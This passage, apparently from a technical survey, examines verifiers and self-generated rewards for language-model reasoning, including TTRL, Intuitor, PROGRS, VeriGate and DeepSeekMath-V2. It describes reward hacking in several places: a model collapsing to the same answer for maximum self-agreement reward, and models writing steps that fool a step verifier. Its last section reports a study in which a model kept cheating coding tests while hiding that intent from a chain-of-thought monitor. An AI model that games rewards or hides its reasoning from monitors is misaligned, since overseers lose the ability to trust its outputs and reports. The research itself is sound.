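For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, best-of-N with 32 checks per solution matched the majority vote with a quarter as many solutions. With equal computation, the vote was better over most of the range of compute budgets. The table shows how much more computation the verifier needed to match the vote and to clearly beat the vote's best result. The trained verifiers learned from checks written by GPT-4o, while the prompted ones had no special training.

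| Model and test | Verifier | Computation to match the vote | Gain over the vote's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | trained | 8 times | 3.8% for 128 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | trained | 16 times | almost double for 256 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | trained | 64 times | 5.4% for 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | prompted | 4 times | 1.7% for 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | prompted | 4 times | 2.5% for 16 times |

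The vote stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so more computation was useful only if spent on something other than voting. The verifier helped most on hard problems, where the relative improvement for Llama-3.1-8B was up to 30%.

The smaller gains in the table are uncertain. Singhi and colleagues used 128 MATH problems, so a gain of 1.7% is about two problems. They also tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama on 64 GPQA questions. The 2.5% gain there amounts to fewer than two questions and took 256 times the computation.

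A trained Llama-3.1-8B verifier needed up to 16 times less computation than a prompted one to reach the same accuracy. Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a large computing budget between writing solutions and checking them. In their main experiment, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution to the power 0.39. With 16 times the budget, a system should therefore write about five times as many solutions and do three times as many checks of each.

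Verifiers that write out their checks need a lot of computation. A verifier that reads a solution and outputs only a score needs much less. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found that such verifiers did worse than a majority vote when they chose the answer alone. Combining their scores with the vote raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by up to 5.1% over voting alone, with only 2% more computation. Even a much smaller gain could be worthwhile for so little extra computation.

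### Outcome and process verifiers across 14 subjects

Most of the evidence for step labels comes from maths, including the 2023 comparison in which a process-supervised verifier clearly beat an outcome-supervised one. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the advantage extends to other subjects. They trained four kinds of verifier, which differed in whether they used outcome or step labels and whether they output a score directly or wrote out a check first.

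In maths, where people had labelled the steps, the results matched earlier work. Verifiers that only output a score did better with step labels than with outcome labels, and verifiers that wrote out checks did better than those that did not.

The researchers then used MMLU-Pro, a test that covers 14 subjects and has ten options per question. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B labelled their steps. Among the verifiers that only output a score, those trained on step labels now did no better than those trained on outcome labels. The generative verifier trained on outcome labels was the most reliable of the four and improved results in every subject, while the one trained on step labels was not competitive.

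Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to the length of the solutions. A process-supervised verifier rejects a solution if it finds any step wrong, so each extra step adds another chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 2% per step and the errors are independent, the verifier would wrongly reject 18% of correct ten-step solutions and 64% of correct 50-step solutions. Long solutions are also more likely to contain a mistake that the model later corrects. A verifier that stops at the first mistake does not evaluate the correction, whereas an outcome-supervised verifier can assess the whole solution.

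Errors in the step labels made this worse. When the researchers added artificial errors to the maths labels, the step-trained verifier that only output a score was particularly sensitive to them, while the outcome-trained generative verifier still performed well.

The step-trained generative verifier also coped with the artificial errors in maths, so its failure in the other subjects needs another explanation. Lee and colleagues trained it only on written checks that agreed with the labels on every step up to the first mistake. Long checks have more chances to disagree, so this filter changed the mix of lengths in the training data. In maths, filtering left about 35,000 checks for each of the two generative verifiers. Across the 14 subjects, it left 172,000 for the outcome-trained verifier and only 94,000 for the step-trained one.

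The study therefore supports using outcome labels over step labels from a language model. It does not show how well human step labels would work in law or medicine, where they would be expensive to collect. Other kinds of step label may also transfer better. *ContextPRM* (2025) trained a process-supervised verifier to judge whether each step follows coherently from its context, instead of whether it is correct in isolation, and reported consistent gains in subjects outside maths.

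### Labels, costs and typical failures

The costs in the table are in addition to generating the samples, which every method needs for choosing among several answers.

| Signal | Labels | Extra cost | Decision it suits | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement | none | almost none | choosing an answer when wrong answers are scattered; stopping sampling early | the model repeats one mistake |
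| P(True) | none for ranking; some marked answers for calibration | a short prompt and one token per sample | weighting a vote | the model approves an error it believes |
| Trained stated confidence | reference answers for the training questions | a few tokens per answer, more with a written analysis | abstaining | confidence is similar for all answers to a question |
| Probe | marked answers to similar questions | very little, but needs access to activations | abstaining; ending reasoning early | poor transfer to other kinds of question |
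| Outcome-supervised verifier that only outputs a score | reference answers for the training questions | one reading of each sample | weighting a vote | a large search finds wrong solutions with high scores |
| Process-supervised verifier that only outputs a score | judgments of steps by people, software or models | one reading of each sample | best-of-N in maths; locating mistakes | noisy labels and false alarms in long solutions |
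| Outcome-supervised generative verifier | reference answers and examples of good checks | up to about two solutions' worth of text per check | hard questions with a large budget | it accepts plausible errors from strong models |

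## What happens when the score becomes a training reward

Using a score to choose among finished samples doesn't change what the model writes. If a verifier overrates a certain kind of wrong solution, the mistake does little harm as long as such solutions are rare and the verifier chooses among only a few samples. But developers also use scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which can teach the model to write those wrong solutions often.

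In the earlier case, one solution in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any right one. If each round of training doubles the odds that the model writes such solutions, ten rounds raise their share from 0.1% to about half. Researchers call this reward hacking: the model earns more reward by exploiting a fault in the score. In their survey, Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become more vulnerable to exploitation and correlated errors as they rest on less independent evidence.

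### Rewarding agreement with the majority

A majority vote can replace the reference answer in training. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without using the reference answers. The model wrote 64 solutions to each question, and the most common answer became the label. The researchers then trained the model on 32 of those solutions, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right before and after separate training on each test.

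| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 29.1% | 27.7% |

On MATH-500, the gains came close to those from training on the same questions with reference answers. The trained model's single answers were also right more often than the original model's majority vote. The trained model can surpass that vote because the system takes new votes as the model improves, so the labels can improve too.

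Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish a solution properly. Before training, a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability was limiting its accuracy. Training cut its average response to the easiest problems from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072. Its accuracy rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest problems and by 17 on the hardest.

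On AIME 2024, the initial vote gave the right label only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that a wrong label still gives the correct reward of 0 to any wrong answer that differs from it. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the model's samples, so most samples were wrong and did not match the label.

The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because whenever the label is wrong, every rewarded sample is wrong too. In the running example, the six samples that answer 84 would get a reward of 1, and the three that give the right answer, 96, would get 0. Only the remaining sample, which answers 72, would get the correct reward. If each round of training doubled the odds of answering 84, its share would rise from 60% to 75%, 86% and then 92% over three rounds, while the share for 96 would fall from 30% to 6%. The high agreement would then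 look like strong evidence for 84, even though training had produced it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle and uses checks by external tools to correct the label.

Longer training can reduce accuracy as well as strengthen existing mistakes. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, also rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for agreeing with its own majority answer, but tested it on competition problems outside the training data. With two of their three training sets, its best accuracy was about the same as when it was trained with reference answers. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy reached with reference answers, then fell sharply.

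The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. The outputs had become strings of almost random tokens followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. A model that always gives the same answer agrees with itself perfectly, so it gets the maximum reward. The same collapse occurred on an easier set after more than two passes through the data.

Shafayat and colleagues did not see this collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model quickly settled on one answer to each problem, after which all its samples got the same reward and it had nothing more to learn. A large dataset keeps supplying new problems on which the model can increase its reward by becoming more consistent. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that models improve at first and then collapse, and finds that small datasets prevent the collapse.

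Three changes helped:

- stopping training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with reference answers, for which 1% of the harder dataset was enough
- taking the majority labels from the original model and keeping them fixed
- training only on the third of the problems on which the original model agreed with itself most

Fixed labels kept training stable and worked about as well as updated ones. The model can't change a fixed label by changing its answers, which removes the incentive to give every question the same answer. But if the original majority was wrong, the label stays wrong. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also separates the reward from the model being trained, and adds a second version of the data as a cross-check. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a label only if agreement is strong, which filters out weak majorities but not strong ones that are wrong.

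More samples can't solve this problem. In the preprint *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate errors caused by drawing too few samples from those that remain because the model's most likely answer is wrong. They conclude that it is generally impossible to identify the second kind without outside supervision. In the running example, the votes split six, three and one whether the right answer is 84 or 96, so a system cannot choose the right label from the counts alone. Their method therefore makes smaller changes to the model when the vote is unreliable, which limits only the harm from drawing too few samples.

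### Rewarding the model's own certainty

A reward based on the model's certainty doesn't even require final answers that a program can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards a measure called self-certainty. For a response of n tokens and a vocabulary of V possible tokens, it is

−(1/(nV)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢⱼ),

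where pᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j at position i. The score is zero if the model considers every token equally likely and rises as its predictions become less even. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.51.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems with this reward and compared the results with those from training on reference answers and on majority votes. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write programs, and CRUXEval tests whether it can predict a program's output.

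| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Reference answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty did slightly worse on maths but better on code, even though all the training problems were maths. Zhao and colleagues attribute the transfer to rewarding the whole response instead of only its final answer. The same training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.2% to 71.1%. Before training, the model tended to write repetitive text, so the reward probably brought out ability it already had.

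Later work questioned whether such gains last. *No Free Lunch* (2025) tested several rewards based on a model's internal signals and found that they improved maths reasoning at first, but that accuracy fell below its starting level with more training. Models that had already been instruction-tuned improved little. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) also questions whether raising average self-certainty gives lasting gains. It proposes comparing the certainty of several responses and using the signal selectively.

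Averaging over tokens is an obvious weakness, since Bahuguna found that average token uncertainty mostly reflected how predictable the prose was. A model rewarded for a similar average can raise its reward by writing more predictable text, whether or not the answer improves. The calibration rewards discussed earlier avoid this by comparing the model's confidence with whether its answer was marked correct.

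### Why DeepSeek did not reward steps

Process-supervised verifiers offer more independent evidence than a model's own votes or certainty, but they also make mistakes that training can exploit. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, trained its 2025 reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 without one. In *DeepSeek-R1*, it gave three reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale.
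- A learned verifier leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process.

DeepSeek still considered such verifiers useful for ranking finished answers, but judged their benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation.

Experiments in *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) support the concern about reward hacking. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on maths problems with the product of a verifier's step scores as the reward, it solved 31.2% of GSM8K, compared with 71.1% when the reward was based on final answers. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the two rewards gave almost the same result, 92.0% and 92.3%, so rewarding step scores does not always cause a collapse.

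A second verifier helped show what had gone wrong. On a set of hard problems, the model trained on step scores averaged 0.51 from the verifier used in training but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's verifier, which was not used in training. Only about 2% of its answers were correct. In one example, it wrote a neatly numbered solution to a geometry problem that got a high score despite a basic reasoning error.

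The way step scores combine into a reward can also encourage hacking. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the conditional verifier, found that with earlier designs the reward kept rising during training while accuracy fell. Their verifier predicts h(t), the chance that a solution first goes wrong at step t, and the reward for that step is log(1 − h(t)). In the earlier example, where h was 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the rewards are about −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69. They add up to −1.02, the logarithm of the solution's 0.36 chance of being right.

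No step can earn a positive reward under this rule, so a model can't raise the total by adding unnecessary steps. Zhang and colleagues report that training this way reached about the same accuracy as training on reference answers and was less prone to reward hacking. The method still needs reference answers to label the solutions used to train the verifier, but not for the new problems the verifier then scores. A model could still raise its reward by finding steps for which the verifier wrongly predicts a low h.

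### Letting the checked answer limit the step scores

Two designs from 2026 keep the reward for right answers and give step scores a smaller role. Both build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of solutions to each problem. A solution's advantage is usually its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

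If every solution in the group is wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no guidance. Agrawal and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter model got every sampled solution wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems and on 82.9% of problems in a harder set. Step scores can distinguish between these wrong solutions.

#### PROGRS

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) introduces PROGRS, which adds a bonus based on step scores to each solution's advantage. For a wrong solution, the bonus is based on its score minus the average score of the wrong solutions in its group. The bonuses for wrong solutions therefore add up to zero, and if the verifier overrates all of them equally, the error has no effect. Right solutions keep their full scores.

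One problem asked for the largest value of a fraction, and the model got 3/4 by assuming that all four variables were equal. The right answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The reasoning was orderly, and the verifier scored it 0.736. PROGRS subtracted the average score of the wrong solutions, 0.643, which left a bonus of 0.093 before applying the weight given to all bonuses. PROGRS also lowers a solution's score if the verifier's confidence changes abruptly from one step to the next.

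With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and eight solutions per problem, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500. Training on final answers alone reached 68.4% with eight solutions and 69.7% with sixteen. Without centring the scores of wrong solutions, PROGRS reached only 67.8%, so the raw step scores lowered accuracy. On AMC, the full method reached 59.0%, compared with 52.0% for training on final answers alone with sixteen solutions.

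The results for a 7-billion-parameter model were mixed. PROGRS with eight solutions had the highest accuracy on MATH-500, at 81.5%, but on AMC it reached 57.0%, while one of the versions trained only on final answers reached 66.0%. The comparisons leave out the computation used by the step verifier, so they do not show that PROGRS needs less computation for a given accuracy.

#### VeriGate

VeriGate trains on final answers in the usual way unless every sampled solution is wrong, in which case it uses step scores. Each step's reward is then its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so a step gets more credit if good steps follow it. For a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the rewards are 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. VeriGate then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation.

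The table shows accuracy averaged over six maths tests.

| Training reward | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers, standard GRPO | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Final answers, a corrected version of GRPO | 26.6% | not reported |
| Product of step scores | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Product of step scores, only when all solutions are wrong | 26.7% | not reported |
| VeriGate's step rewards on every problem | 21.7% | not reported |
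| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12% for the two models. Those figures average the relative gains on six tests, so a small test can change them a lot. For example, the larger model solved one more of the 30 AIME problems, which raised its score from 6.7% to 10.0% and counts as a 50% improvement. In percentage points, the average gains over standard GRPO were 3.0 and 1.6. The smaller model gained only 1.2 points over the corrected version of GRPO, and most of its gain over the standard version came from AMC.

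Restricting when step scores were used mattered more than their exact form. For the smaller model, the restriction raised average accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7% with the simple product, and from 21.7% to 27.8% with VeriGate's own step rewards. On hard problems, Math-Shepherd's verifier also gave VeriGate's solutions higher scores than the product-trained model's (0.14 against 0.03), although about 2% of answers were right for both models.

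VeriGate still relies on the step verifier where it is least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that the verifier's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder sets, and problems on which every attempt fails are usually hard. They prove that adding the same amount to every summed reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the advantages. But a trick that raises one solution's rewards more than the others' can still increase that solution's advantages. For instance, because the rewards add up step scores, splitting a solution into more steps could raise the reward for its early steps.

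### Checking the checker of proofs

A mathematical proof usually has no final answer to compare with a reference, so a reward for proofs has to come from judging the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), DeepSeek trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and then score it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, one with minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw gets 0. The closer the verifier's score was to a human expert's, the higher its reward.

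This reward has a gap like the one that allows trace errors. The verifier can correctly give a bad proof 0 while listing a fault that does not exist. DeepSeek therefore trained another model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and included its rating in the verifier's reward. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate.

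The model that writes the proofs, called the prover, also has to assess its own work. If the verifier scores the proof s, the prover scores it s′, and the prover's written assessment gets a quality rating of m, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

0.76s + 0.24m(1 − |s′ − s|).

The table shows the reward when the written assessment gets the top rating, m = 1.

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
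|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof has failed, a prover earns more by admitting it than by claiming the proof is complete. It has no reason to fail on purpose, because a good proof earns much more. But this reward does not train the prover to report calibrated confidence. If a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, the factor 1 − |s′ − s| averages 0.6 when the prover claims 1 and 0.5 when it claims 0.5. The prover therefore does best by claiming that the proof is complete and not mentioning the 40% risk.

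As the prover improved, its proofs became harder to grade. DeepSeek then labeled new proofs automatically by running the verifier many times on each one and using the meta-verifier to check the faults the verifier reported. These labels replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Like the pooled checks used to label reasoning steps, they can still contain mistakes that the verifier makes repeatedly.

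Using a large amount of computation to write, check and revise proofs, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90. These results are strong evidence that a learned verifier can support training on proofs. However, they do not show how much of the performance came from the training reward and how much came from the long search at test time, which used the same kind of checking.

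### Whether to grade a model's reasoning

One argument for rewarding sound steps, known as process supervision, is that it makes models easier to oversee. A reward for the final answer alone can reinforce any method that produces that answer, including faulty reasoning or cheating on the test. Lightman and colleagues argued in 2023 that process supervision is safer because it rewards the model for following reasoning that people have approved. It should also make the reasoning easier to read, since people have to understand a step before they can approve it.

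The opposing argument is that reasoning is useful for oversight only if the model has no incentive to make it look good. Developers can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, for signs of cheating. If a grader reads this reasoning during training and penalizes suspicious passages, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

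Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI observed both effects in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating the tests. They used another language model as a monitor to detect cheating from the chain of thought, and added its verdict to the reward. A little of this training reduced cheating. With more, the model continued to cheat but its chain of thought no longer revealed an intent to cheat, so the monitor missed much of the cheating.

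The experiment penalized signs of bad intent, whereas a process-supervised verifier checks whether steps are right. Both methods reward text for how it looks to a grader, so the same incentive can still arise. In the VeriGate experiments, the model that scored 0.51 with one verifier and 0.03 with another had apparently learned to write steps that suited the first. Its written reasoning had become a poor guide to whether its answers were right, though there is no sign that it was hiding anything.

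*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) states that OpenAI's automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. This leaves the chain of thought available for monitoring, but the graders cannot give feedback on its individual steps. A right answer reached through a wrong step in the chain of thought earns the full reward unless the mistake also appears in the part the grader reads.

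DeepSeekMath-V2 suggests a way to keep some of that feedback, because its verifier grades only the finished proof and the prover's written assessment. A developer could demand rigorous steps in the text meant for readers and leave the earlier chain of thought ungraded. PROGRS and VeriGate do not make this separation, since their verifiers score the same worked solution in which the model reasons.
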